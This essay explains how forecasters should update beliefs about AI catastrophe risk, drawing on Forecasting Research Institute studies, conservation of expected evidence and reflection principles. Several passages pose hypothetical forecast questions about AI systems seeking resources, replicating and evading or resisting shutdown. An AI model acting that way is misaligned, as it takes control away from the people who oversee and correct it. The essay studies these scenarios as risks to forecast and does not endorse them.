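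One of the worried participants in the 2023 study, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Wesley, had to forecast whether AI models would "demonstrate" a tendency to seek resources and self-preservation. Wesley called the forecast "essentially meaningless" because so much depended on who was judging. Vague questions can also create false disagreements. If a question asks about an AI that resists shutdown, a worried person may picture one that defies governments, while a sceptic pictures one that meets the definition only on a technicality. They will give different posteriors even if they would react identically to any actual case.

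A definition can also be so strict that it misses the event that matters. In the survey for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert thought it 50% likely that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not count because Anthropic had already released both models and the question covered only initial releases. Anyone who had planned to treat government alarm as a warning, and had used this definition, would have had to record that no warning had occurred.

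It helps to write down a few imaginary near misses and say in advance which would count. The forecaster can also name a judge who may accept an equivalent event, but must then predict the judge's decision as well. Clara could also keep a strict and a loose version of her warning, with a separate posterior for each.

### How much a question is worth

A well-defined warning is still of little use if neither answer would change her mind much. To tell good questions from bad ones, we need the expected *size* of the update, because conservation of expected evidence makes the average change zero for every question.

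The institute's measure is the *value of information*, the amount by which she expects an answer to reduce her uncertainty. Her uncertainty at credence p is its entropy,

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 bit at 50% and falls to zero at certainty. The value of a question is then

h(P(H)) − P(W) × h(P(H|W)) − P(¬W) × h(P(H|¬W))

At 8%, Clara's uncertainty is 0.40 bits. The warning would raise it to 0.72, since 20% is closer to 50% than 8% is, and the absence of the warning would lower it to 0.24. The weighted average is 0.36, so she expects to gain 0.04 bits. Learning whether the catastrophe will happen would remove all 0.40, so her question provides, on average, about 10% as much information. By the same measure, the previous section's warning with likelihoods of 95% and 85% provides 1.4%, and the one with 95% and 20% provides 36%.

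Some other measures use only the likelihood ratio. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) repeats Rosenberg and colleagues' objection that this ignores how probable the event is. The sceptics in the 2023 study said that two escalating AI disasters by 2030 would raise their forecast from about 0.1% to 1.3%, but they gave those disasters only about a 0.2% chance, so they expected to learn almost nothing from the question. Such an event is still worth including on a list of alarms, and Rosenberg and colleagues list it separately as a "red flag".

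### Conditional trees

The institute first used the measure to look for better questions. Between May 2022 and October 2023, its researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three *superforecasters*, generalists with outstanding forecasting records (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, *Conditional Trees*, 2024). Each interviewee named events that would greatly change their estimate of the chance that AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100, then named further events that would matter if the first ones happened. The branching result is called a conditional tree.

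The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with exact criteria. One warning, for example, would count if by 2030 AI systems kept at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or froze assets affecting at least 1% of its people for over a year. Eight superforecasters then gave conditional forecasts. On average, the interview questions that resolve by 2030 were worth nine times as much to them as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. The best interview question, about large-scale deaths from AI followed by an ineffectual response, was worth 6.3% of the oracle's answer, compared with 0.28% for the best website question.

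Eight people is a small sample, and the website users did not write their questions for this purpose. Still, the result suggests that people learn little about the danger from the AI milestones they like to bet on. Language models do not yet help much in finding better questions. Dai and colleagues had eight models propose questions that would shift prices on a prediction market, and even the best three only narrowly beat a baseline with random timing.

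### Sceptics and worriers in 2023

Rosenberg and colleagues ran the other study in April and May 2023 with 22 participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the work, had recommended many of them. The hypothesis was that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

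Over eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate went from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics put in a median of 80 hours and the concerned group 31. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably does not explain the gap. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to that spring's political reaction to AI.

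Their main task was to find *cruxes*, questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds the most. Here are the median answers to six of the 37 they forecast:

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
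| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Major powers officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% / 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.1% |
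| AI forecasts better than ten superforecasters | 33% | 26% / 21% | 19% | 0.2% / 0.1% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so a row need not obey the equation even if every participant did.)

Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If the alignment researchers had halved their estimates, the concerned group would have moved a long way, but the median sceptic would not have moved. Even these questions were worth only 2.4% as much as the oracle's answer for the median concerned participant and 1.2% for the median sceptic. With each person's own best question instead, the medians were 5.3% and 9.5%. Because the sceptics started so low, the 1/x rule also limited their expected updates.

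The question in the first row narrowed the gap between the two sides the most. For the middle-ranking pair on this question, the sceptic "Blake" started at 0.2% and the worried "Yael" at 22.9%. If evaluators found the dangerous abilities, Yael would rise to 30.5% and Blake would hardly move, so they would disagree more. If they didn't, Yael would fall to 19.4%. Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%. Using a compromise of 22%, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer should close about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point.

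Yael cannot expect to move closer to Blake, because by her own probabilities her future credence averages 22.9%, which is what it is now. By Blake's probabilities it averages 21.1%, so Blake expects the gap between them to shrink by nearly two points. The 5% comes from using the midpoint of their two probabilities for the finding.

One sceptic worked out conservation of expected evidence partway through the project. The sceptic had put the risk at 0.000001%, and guessed in a call that there was perhaps an even chance of revising that forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards. The sceptic then reasoned, "Maybe that means my forecast is too low", and raised it tenfold, then tenfold again "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

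These numbers are rough. Participants spent about ten minutes on most of the questions. They answered the question about evaluators twice, with slightly different wording each time, and the concerned group's median was 40% after ten minutes and 25% after an hour.

### What has happened since

The mathematics question has the clearest answer so far. The list included the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The community behind the proof checker Lean certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. A panel decides the formal verdict, but a no seems very unlikely.

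Both groups had thought such a proof unlikely, and the sceptics had given it twice the chance that the concerned group did. Even so, it should hardly change either group's estimate of the risk, because participants had judged in advance that AI's mathematical ability is weak evidence about whether it will cause a catastrophe. The median sceptic expected to put the risk at 0.12% after the proof, and the median concerned participant expected to be slightly *less* worried than if it had not happened. Someone who is now much more frightened because of the proof should ask whether they would have disagreed with the participants' judgement in 2023.

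The question about forecasting skill comes due in 2030, but a yes already looks much more likely than either group thought. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that the institute found in July 2026 that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark. The question about evaluators remains open, though the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 is relevant to it. We don't yet know whether the 22 participants have updated as they said they would. Rosenberg and colleagues expected to learn most when the questions come due in 2030.

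Neither side has a clearly better forecasting record yet. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress over the following period the most, but that AI experts underestimated it too.

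Since 2025 the institute has also surveyed a larger panel every month. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and this happened about a year later. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists estimated AI's effect on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale, then did so again nine months later. Among those who answered both times, experts' estimates rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. We can't tell whether they moved by the right amount, because they had not written down beforehand what they would think if AI progressed as it did.

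The panel's survey of May and June 2026 comes closer to Clara's exercise. Experts estimated the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity, on the supposition of slow or of rapid AI progress by 2030. By 2050 the medians were 1% and 5%, and by 2030 they were 0.08% and 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' overall figures as 2% by 2050 and 0.3% by 2030. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, the overall figures would imply a 25% chance of rapid progress on the longer horizon and 24% on the shorter. The two should agree, since the speed of progress by 2030 is the same in both, and they do. (Medians need not behave so well, and progress could also fall somewhere in between.)

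The median expert also gave a 62% chance to a smaller AI disaster by 2050, one that kills at least 50 people or does 100 billion dollars of damage. Any catastrophe on the larger scale would also count as a smaller disaster, so someone with these median credences who learns only that a smaller disaster will happen by 2050 should go from 2% to exactly the ceiling, which is 2/62, or 3.2%. An early disaster could justify a larger rise. The experts' answers imply about a 15% chance of one by 2031, which would allow a rise to 13% at most. The experts would have to give a conditional forecast for an early disaster too, to show how much of that rise they would make.

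AI systems now produce forecasts of this kind every week. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) includes models' estimates of catastrophic risk if AI advances faster or slower than expected. But *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasting among the skills that AI forecasters have yet to demonstrate. Conditional forecasts are hard to score, whoever makes them, because the warning either comes or does not, and nobody sees what would have followed in the other case.

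## Which foreseeable changes of belief are errors

Few people write conditional forecasts, but many record a series of estimates. Suppose Dana put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 4% in 2022, 6% in 2023, 9% in 2024 and 13% in 2025. These estimates alone don't prove that she should have foreseen the rise and moved to 13% at the start, though a critic who says so may be right. Conservation of expected evidence fixes only the average of the credences she might hold later, so a rise can still be more likely than a fall. The traveller who was 99% sure of her train time was almost certain to become more confident, but she had no reason to raise her credence before she looked.

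*Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* begins its list of errors with the common belief that nobody can predict the direction of their next update. That belief is exactly true only in symmetric cases, such as when the odds are even and the evidence is equally likely to point either way.

When the odds are not even, new evidence usually favours the answer already considered more likely. Greg Lewis, who set out this argument in 2022, used the French presidential election as an example. That January, forecasters gave Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of winning. Someone who agreed should have expected the next piece of campaign news to favour him, because he would probably win and news tends to favour the eventual winner. Suppose good news would raise her estimate to 63% and bad news would lower it to 54%. For the average to stay at 60%, good news must be twice as likely as bad. After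 a run of good news, her estimate would have climbed steadily even though she had reacted correctly every time.

Someone who gives an AI catastrophe a 5% chance should normally expect to become less worried. If she eventually learns the truth, she should think there is a 95% chance that her estimate will fall to zero. Carlsmith noticed that his own 5% estimate seemed to imply this. Perhaps he should have thought he was already near the highest level of worry he would ever endorse, but he doubts he would have said so if asked. A sceptic who expects to become more worried therefore needs a reason for expecting it, though there are good ones.

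### Questions with a deadline

*Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* quotes a puzzle from Scott Alexander about a forecast that fell almost every day on Metaculus, a forecasting website. He wrote that we would be surprised if a stock fell for twenty days in a row, because investors would notice the pattern and end it by betting on a further fall.

Many forecasting questions ask whether something will happen by a certain date. On these questions, even a perfect forecaster will usually lower her forecast many days in a row. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening within a year, with the same chance each day until it does, about one in a thousand. If the event happens tomorrow, her forecast should jump to 100%. Otherwise it should fall from 30% to 29.93%, because one fewer day remains. There is a 98% chance that her forecast will fall twenty days in a row, which would bring it to 28.6%. After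 six months without the event, it would be 16%.

An investor can't expect to profit from this pattern. Suppose a ticket pays 100 dollars if the event happens, and he sells one for 30 dollars, planning to buy it back the next day. He will almost certainly gain seven cents, but about one time in a thousand he will lose 70 dollars, so his average gain is zero.

A deadline can also make worry rise. *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* describes someone who expects an AI apocalypse unless somebody finds a way to align AI, and who thinks a solution could be found at any time. Each month without one slightly raises this person's estimate of the chance of an apocalypse, and a credible solution would lower it sharply.

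To compare the two kinds of deadline, suppose Eva and Finn both put the risk at 20%. Eva thinks a catastrophe could strike at any time in the next ten years. Finn thinks it will come at the end of the ten years unless somebody finds a solution first. As long as nothing happens, their estimates move apart:

| Uneventful years | Eva | Finn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 18% | 23% |
| 2 | 16% | 28% |
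| 5 | 11% | 45% |
| 9 | 2% | 85% |

Eva and Finn are both following the rule. Eva's small falls balance the small chance of a catastrophe that would raise her estimate to 100%. Finn's rises balance a 15% chance each year of a solution that would lower his to zero. He can be 85% sure that he will be more worried next year, but there is only a 45% chance that his worry will rise five years in a row. Someone who saw only their published estimates might call Finn slow and Eva complacent. Judging them requires knowing what each was waiting for, and people rarely share that much of their reasoning.

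### A danger that depends on something likely

Carlsmith gives another example, from the AI researcher Katja Grace. A woman in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles downriver. If there isn't one, a sign a mile ahead will say "No waterfall". If there is one, she thinks it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her, so her credence that she will die is 0.8 × 10%, or 8%. At the one-mile mark, there is an 80% chance that she will see no sign, which would raise her credence to 10%, and a 20% chance that she will see the sign, which would lower it to zero. So she expects to become more worried about dying, even though she thinks she will probably survive. If she does, she thinks there is a 90% chance that the waterfall will be small and she will stop worrying after going over it.

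Similarly, the chance of a car accident today rises as the time to leave for a planned trip approaches and nobody cancels, then falls as the remaining distance shrinks.

Many views about AI have this form. Suppose someone thinks that AI more capable than humans is 70% likely by 2070, that it would bring a 5% risk of catastrophe, and that without it there is almost no risk. Her estimate of the risk today is 3.5%, and it will rise to 5% as it becomes clear that such AI is coming. If a danger can arise only through some development, learning only that the development will happen raises her credence in the danger exactly to the ceiling for a predicted warning, which is her prior credence in the danger divided by her prior credence in the development.

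If she thinks the development is more likely than not, her worry can't even double in this way. Suppose the woman in the boat passes the one-mile mark, sees no sign and finds she is now at 50%. The missing sign can't account for that. Either she has noticed something else she didn't expect, or she never believed 8%.

The explanation also depends on the order in which the evidence arrives. Suppose she can listen for the waterfall, and would hear a roar with 90% probability from a big one and 10% from a small one. If she can hear it only during the second mile, she will still probably go to 10% first. But if she can already hear it at the one-mile mark, there are three possibilities:

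| At the one-mile mark | Chance | Credence that she will die |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 20% | 0% |
| No sign, no roar | 66% | 1.2% |
| No sign, roar | 14% | 50% |

The average is still 8%, but she now expects, at odds of about six to one, to become less worried. A sceptic about AI can therefore use the river to explain her rising worry only if she expects to get evidence that powerful AI is coming well before she gets much evidence about whether it is safe. This defence is much weaker if she also says that we can learn a lot about later systems from tests on today's.

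### "Just update all the way"

Yudkowsky once wrote on Facebook that being a slightly better Bayesian means watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" years after you jumped ahead, which leaves your own beliefs free to move at random. He wondered whether Metaculus would be saner if it predicted what its own forecast would be in three years. His wording is general, though one reader thought he meant only that AI forecasts should have anticipated recent progress. Others have turned the complaint into advice to "just update all the way" if your estimate keeps creeping upwards.

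Lewis answers that a rational forecast looks like a symmetric random walk only in special cases. Usually the possible changes are skewed, with a likely small move in one direction and an unlikely large move in the other, as with Eva and Finn. He also warns against admiring people because the crowd keeps moving towards them. Suppose the consensus rightly gives each of ten events a 90% chance, and nine of them happen. A man who says 99% every time is a worse forecaster than the consensus, even though it moves towards him nine times out of ten and he may conclude that he is ahead of everyone else. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, adds up the squared errors on both possible answers, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. He averages 0.196 and the consensus 0.180, because his larger error on the one miss outweighs his smaller errors on the other nine events.

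"Update all the way" is good advice in some cases. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* mentions someone who thinks one particular obstacle stops AI from being dangerous. If that obstacle disappears, she should move at once, rather than gradually, to whatever she would believe without it. *Understanding Eliezer's "Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction"* discusses Yudkowsky's related claim that if almost anything someone could learn about a subject would raise their credence to about the same level, their credence should already be near that level. The planning fallacy is a familiar example. People estimate how long a project will take as if everything will go smoothly, although they expect some setback to delay it. They should add the extra time now, without knowing what will go wrong.

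We can tell these cases from innocent drift by looking for an unlikely event that would move the estimate sharply the other way. If Dana thinks there is a 90% chance that her estimate will rise by two points in the coming year, then it has to fall by 18 points on average in the remaining 10% of cases. That is possible if her estimate is now 40%, but an estimate of 10% can fall by only ten points, so a rise she thinks 90% likely can be at most about 1.1 points. If she expects to become more worried and can't think of anything that would make her much less worried, she should raise her estimate today.

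Yudkowsky's defenders can reasonably reply that even if good forecasters often produce steady trends, sluggish ones produce them more often, so a trend is still some evidence of sluggishness. One commenter guessed that a trend on Metaculus was about twice as likely if its users were sluggish, though he said the figure was made up. On that guess, someone who started at even odds should be two-thirds sure of sluggishness after seeing a trend. But the ratio must depend on the question. When a deadline is approaching and nothing has happened, nearly everybody's forecast falls, so the trend is almost no evidence about whether a forecaster is sluggish.

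A trend in someone's beliefs can also be a sign that they have moved too far. A comment under *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* describes hearing one person after another announce that they have come to believe something, without knowing what convinced them. Suppose Dana starts at 10% and hears five such announcements, each of which multiplies her odds by 1.5. She goes to 14%, 20%, 27%, 36% and then 46%. But all five people had read the same technical paper, which deserves a likelihood ratio of only 3 and would have taken her to 25%. If she extrapolates the trend, she will go well past 46%, when she should go back down to 25%. This is correlation neglect again, and it is harder to notice when the repetitions are months apart.

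### Testing a record for too much movement

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives a test that works without knowing what evidence a person saw. It defines the *movement* in a record as the sum of the squared changes in credence, and the uncertainty at credence p as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at certainty. This measure is simpler than the entropy we used for Clara's questions, but it behaves similarly. For an ideal reasoner, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, so someone who keeps changing her mind should, on average, be becoming more certain.

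The proof takes one line of algebra. Let p be her credence now and q her next credence. If we subtract the reduction in uncertainty from the movement, we get

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The expected value of q is p by conservation of expected evidence, so the right side is zero on average. The same is true of every later step, and therefore of the whole record. If she eventually learns the truth, her uncertainty ends at zero, so she should expect a total movement of p(1 − p), where p is her starting credence.

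The woman on the river starts at 8%, so she should expect a total of 0.08 × 0.92, or 0.0736. We can check this, going back to the version in which she can't hear the waterfall:

| What happens | Chance | Her credence | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No waterfall | 20% | 8%, 0% | 0.0064 |
| Small waterfall | 72% | 8%, 10%, 0% | 0.0104 |
| Big waterfall | 8% | 8%, 10%, 100% | 0.8104 |

The weighted average of the last column is 0.0736, so her foreseeable rise to 10% passes the test.

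If someone goes from 20% to 30% and back to 20%, each change contributes 0.1², so the movement is 0.02. Her uncertainty rises from 0.16 to 0.21 and then returns to 0.16, so her movement exceeds her overall reduction in uncertainty by 0.02. One such swing is only weak evidence of an error, because the equation holds on average. But from 20% she should expect a total movement of only 0.16 before she learns the truth, and eight round trips would add up to that much.

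More than eight round trips could still be bad luck. Movement can't be negative, so Markov's inequality applies here too, and the total has at most a 5% chance of reaching 3.2, which is 160 round trips. Augenblick and Rabin's tighter formula lowers that threshold to about 109. The movement test is still much more lenient than the 1/x rule, which gave ten round trips between 20% and 30% a chance of less than half a percent. But it catches swings of any pattern, without requiring us to name two levels in advance as the 1/x rule does.

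The test can detect almost nothing from a single record when beliefs drift slowly in one direction, the kind of drift Yudkowsky complains about. Augenblick and Rabin show why with a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe. Suppose he has a 50% chance of getting through the last hundred days without one. If he does, an observer's credence in his victory will climb from 50% to 100% in tiny steps, and the total movement will be under 0.003, about a hundredth of the 0.25 she should have expected. A perfect reasoner will see this happen half the time. We need many records to catch someone whose beliefs move too little. On 200 independent questions that start at 50%, the movement should add up to about 50, with at most a 5% chance of falling outside 14.6 to 85.4. With only twenty questions, there is no lower limit.

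The same arithmetic can be used to estimate how often a belief should change. In *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, Kwa considers a person who starts at 50% and always moves by one percentage point. Each step adds its square, 0.0001, to a total that should average 0.25, so she will need about 2,500 steps to reach certainty, or nearly five a week for ten years. A critic replied with a case in which the 50% is a chance of doom spread evenly over the next ten years, and the only evidence is whether it has happened yet. A week without doom then moves her by only about a tenth of a point, and she has an even chance of never making a one-point change. The expected total is the same in both cases, but it can come from many small steps or one leap. Kwa and the critic agreed that people should not *try* to make weekly changes, because worrying about each news story is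 a poor way to forecast.

### How forecasters change their minds

Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to 593,218 forecasts by 3,408 volunteers on 291 geopolitical questions between 2011 and 2014. The forecasts moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. Volunteers whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to repeat the error in the second half. Prices for sports bets on the exchange Betfair moved less than 5% too much, and only about 1% too much when the smallest trades were excluded. An algorithm's predictions for baseball games moved about 7% too little.

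So the typical volunteer's beliefs swung too much, and extrapolating every trend would probably have made this worse. Checking how often the forecasts came true might not have revealed the problem. Someone who forgets all earlier evidence and reports only what the latest piece suggests can be perfectly calibrated, meaning that events she calls 80% likely happen 80% of the time, even though her beliefs swing far too much.

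*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) found that the most accurate forecasters changed their forecasts often and by small amounts. The study used more than 400,000 forecasts from a four-year tournament run for a US intelligence research agency, and focused mainly on 515 people who had worked alone. On average, people made two forecasts per question and moved by 20 percentage points when they changed one. Superforecasters, who later worked in teams, made five and moved by 11 points. People who made small, frequent changes had an average Brier score of 0.29, where lower is more accurate, compared with 0.43 for those who made large, infrequent changes.

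Atanasov and colleagues' findings are not evidence that making smaller changes to a forecast improves its accuracy. People who made small changes had better forecasts to begin with, so they had less to correct. Frequent updaters started out no better than others but improved more. When the researchers recalculated the forecasts with every change shrunk by up to 30%, the final forecasts became as much as 4% worse. Making the changes 20 to 30% larger improved them by only 0.3%.

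That suggests people reacted slightly too little. But Atanasov and colleagues also ran the movement test and, like Augenblick and Rabin, found too much movement on average, though the small-step forecasters were close to the ideal. Both findings can be true of the same people, because the recalculation scored only the last forecast on each question, while the movement test counts every change along the way. Someone can overreact to several pieces of news in turn and still end up changing her forecast less than all the news together warranted.

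These findings may not carry over to AI risk. About 73% of the tournament's questions were about an event that didn't happen by the deadline, so small downward steps were often the right response. On the remaining questions, people who took smaller steps were not clearly more accurate. The forecasters also learned their scores within months, but no forecasts of catastrophe by 2100 have been scored yet.

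### Judging a record of AI-risk estimates

*We need Git for AI Timelines* proposes that forecasters keep a public log of their estimates, with a reason for each change. If Dana had kept one as she went from 4% to 13%, a reader could check it with these questions:

1. Did she keep answering the same question? If she gave the risk "by 2040" each time, the passing years should have pulled her down a little, so her rise needs more evidence than it first seems to. If she switched from "by 2040" to "ever", part of the rise isn't a change of mind at all.
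2. What would have made her much less worried, and how likely did she think it was? If she expected to climb and could name no such event in 2022, her 4% was too low when she wrote it.
3. How much of the rise comes from something she already thought likely? If she gave advanced AI a 60% chance in 2022, becoming certain of it could take her from 4% to 6.7%. She needs other evidence for the rest.
4. Did each step follow from something new? If she moved three times because of one finding, she should probably go back. If a step came from a change of feeling or from further thought, the theorem doesn't settle whether it was a mistake.
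5. Does she swing back and forth? Her movement so far is 0.0029, and from 4% she should expect 0.038 in total, so there is no sign of it.
6. What happens after similar climbs in her other forecasts? By the 1/x rule, a perfect reasoner at 4% could have up to a 31% chance of reaching 13% at some point, so one climb proves little. But suppose she has often climbed to about 13% on other questions. If those events then happened much more than 13% of the time, she is slow to update, and if they happened much less, she overreacts.

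## When limited reasoners should adopt a foreseen change of mind

Suppose one of Dana's increases came after a frightening demonstration that told her nothing new, and another after an evening spent thinking about things she already knew. Conservation of expected evidence doesn't determine how she should have responded to either. The theorem applies to someone who changes her credences only by conditionalizing on what she learns, and who already knows everything that follows from her beliefs. Nobody meets these conditions, because people forget things, get carried away by a mood and take years to see what their own opinions imply. So a sceptic can accept that he will probably be more worried in three years and still see no reason to adopt that opinion now, since he will also have spent those years listening to worried people.

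This is a good objection, and the answer depends on what the sceptic thinks will change her mind.

### Beliefs she should not copy

David Christensen's counterexample to van Fraassen's reflection principle involves a drug called LSQ, which makes people 99% sure that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you know that you will take LSQ tonight, reflection requires you to be 99% sure now that you can fly. In William Talbott's counterexample, you are eating spaghetti and know that you will later forget this meal and remember only that you have spaghetti one night in ten. You will then give a 10% chance to having eaten it tonight, but that is no reason to doubt now that you are eating it.

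Briggs defends reflection for a person who is certain that she will conditionalize and that what she learns will be true. Both cases break these conditions. LSQ might make her more confident that she can fly than her evidence supports, or it might make her believe something false that would support that confidence, such as that God has told her she can fly. Forgetting breaks the first condition, because someone who conditionalizes never loses evidence.

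Hardly anyone can be certain that she will always reason well, so Briggs adds a version for people with doubts:

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r − D

Here D is the amount by which she expects r to exceed what her evidence will support, supposing she ends up at r. If she expects no error, D is zero and the formula reduces to van Fraassen's principle. If she thinks the drug alone will change her credence, D cancels the whole change and her credence stays where it is.

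In Patrick Maher's example, D falls between these extremes. You are 90% sure that Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed, and he is so persuasive that you will be certain of whatever he tells you. If he says heads, there is a 90% chance that he knows, a 5% chance that he guessed right and a 5% chance that he guessed wrong. Given that you will become certain of heads, your credence in heads should therefore be 95% rather than 100%, so D is 5 points. Comparing averages would not reveal this mistake, because you are equally likely to become certain of heads or of tails, and your expected future credence in heads is therefore 50%, the same as your credence now.

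Briggs also imagines an agnostic who might join a doctoral programme where every professor thinks that people may choose what to believe. The agnostic expects that the programme would leave her 90% sure that God exists. Whether she should move towards that level of confidence now depends on whether she sees the programme as an education, a bad influence or a bit of both.

Some people face a similar question about AI. Hugo puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% and is about to spend a year working with people who put it much higher. He is sure his own estimate will be 40% by the end of the year. He thinks there is a 50% chance that he will have learned things that justify 40%, and a 50% chance that his colleagues will have swayed him while his evidence still supports only 10%. D is then half of the 30-point rise, or 15 points, so his estimate should be 25% today.

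The same reasoning can also justify lowering one's confidence. Luc Bovens describes a scientist at a small-town university who believes she has made a great discovery, but knows that most such scientists come to doubt theirs within three months, and rightly. Briggs accepts that she should lower her confidence now, as long as she expects the coming evidence to be true and not misleading, though it seems odd to tell her to give up her hypothesis before she has seen anything against it. Someone who has just read her first book on AI risk and puts the risk at 60% may be in the same position. If most readers settle at a lower figure because they hear good counterarguments, she should lower her estimate now, but she should ignore the expected drop if it happens only because people get used to the idea.

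Carlsmith gives the example of a person with a fear of flying. She knows that a crash will seem much more likely once she is on the plane, but this is not a reason to raise her estimate of the risk today.

These cases suggest that she should adopt a foreseen belief now only if she expects to reach it by sound reasoning from more evidence than she has today. If she is only partly confident of that, she should move part of the way toward the belief, as Hugo does. The forgotten dinner fails this test because she will have less evidence, and the drug and the plane fail it because she won't be reasoning soundly.

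She also needs to know what her evidence is. Gallow (2018), in *Updating for Externalists*, describes a result of Salow's about people who can't always tell exactly what evidence they have. Such a person could conditionalize faithfully and still design an investigation guaranteed to make her more confident of whatever she liked.

*Weighting Models* reports a more ordinary failure. Participants in its experiments had to weigh several possible explanations of some data, and most commonly gave full weight to whichever fitted best. They often became more certain of a conclusion whatever the data showed. Someone who has one story about AI for bad test results and another for good ones could easily become more worried either way, like the judge in the witch trial. Foreseeing this is no reason to worry more today. She should decide how likely each story is before she sees the results.

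### When a danger finally feels real

When Carlsmith first worked on AI risk, he found the argument strong but did not feel worried. He could picture nuclear war as flames and charred cities, but had trouble picturing how an AI would kill him. He describes this as a split between his head and his gut, which still expected life to go on as normal. At the time he thought his calm might be a sign that the argument was wrong. He later gave that calm less weight because he kept feeling surprised by things he had fully expected.

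For example, a friend told Carlsmith in 2022 that all sorts of intelligent agents would soon be living in simulations, and Carlsmith agreed. The following April, researchers published a paper about 25 AI characters in a simulated town who had organised a Valentine's Day party. When Carlsmith saw the picture of the town, he felt more inclined to believe that we live in a simulation. But a year earlier he would have thought it very likely that he would see something like this. If he had put the probability at 95%, seeing it should have raised his credence that we live in a simulation by at most about a twentieth of its earlier value.

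He found a similar mistake in his 2021 estimate of a 5% risk of catastrophe. Combined with his 65% chance of advanced AI, it implied that if he met machines that surpass people in science, strategy and persuasion, he would be about 92% sure that we would survive them. He expected to be much more scared than that. Soon afterwards he more than doubled his estimate. By the 1/x rule, he should have thought such an increase less than 50% likely when he wrote the report. He isn't sure whether he had received enough worrying new evidence to justify the change, or whether the 5% was just wrong.

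Carlsmith calls siding with his frightened later self a judgement call and gives two reasons for it. His later self will have much more data, and he thinks that people understand some things properly only up close. A soldier on the ground knows what a casualty means in a way that a journalist with accurate casualty numbers may not. Similarly, a patient looking at her own scans seems to learn afresh that she will die, though she already knew it. Carlsmith also borrows a comparison from Katja Grace, who likens calling AI risk abstract to calling the Second World War abstract in 1935.

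The second reason seems weaker to me as an argument about probabilities.

The soldier understands better than the journalist how bad a casualty is, but the journalist has a more accurate count of casualties, and a credence is more like that count. Realising how terrible a catastrophe would be does not make it more likely. Close contact with a danger improves someone's probability estimate only if it gives her new evidence or leads her to draw a conclusion she could have drawn before.

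Seeing a capable AI at work sometimes brings up considerations a person had missed. Carlsmith had never imagined that people would simply talk to advanced AIs, though he had used Apple's voice assistant, Siri, and only needed to picture a smarter one. Similarly, someone who has never pictured what millions of capable AI agents would do all day may have overlooked most of the ways they could cause harm. If seeing one at work makes her think of them, her estimate of the risk should rise.

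Close contact can also exaggerate a danger. The nervous flyer is reacting to noise and height, which are the same on safe flights, so her fear has a likelihood ratio of 1. Ida has never met a really humanlike AI and expects her first meeting with one to frighten her. If she thinks the chance of this is 90% whether or not such systems are dangerous, her fright should not change her estimate of the danger. An experienced engineer's unease about a system's logs may deserve more weight. If he feels it 60% of the time when there is a serious fault and 10% of the time when there isn't, it should multiply the odds of a serious fault by six, even if he can't explain it.

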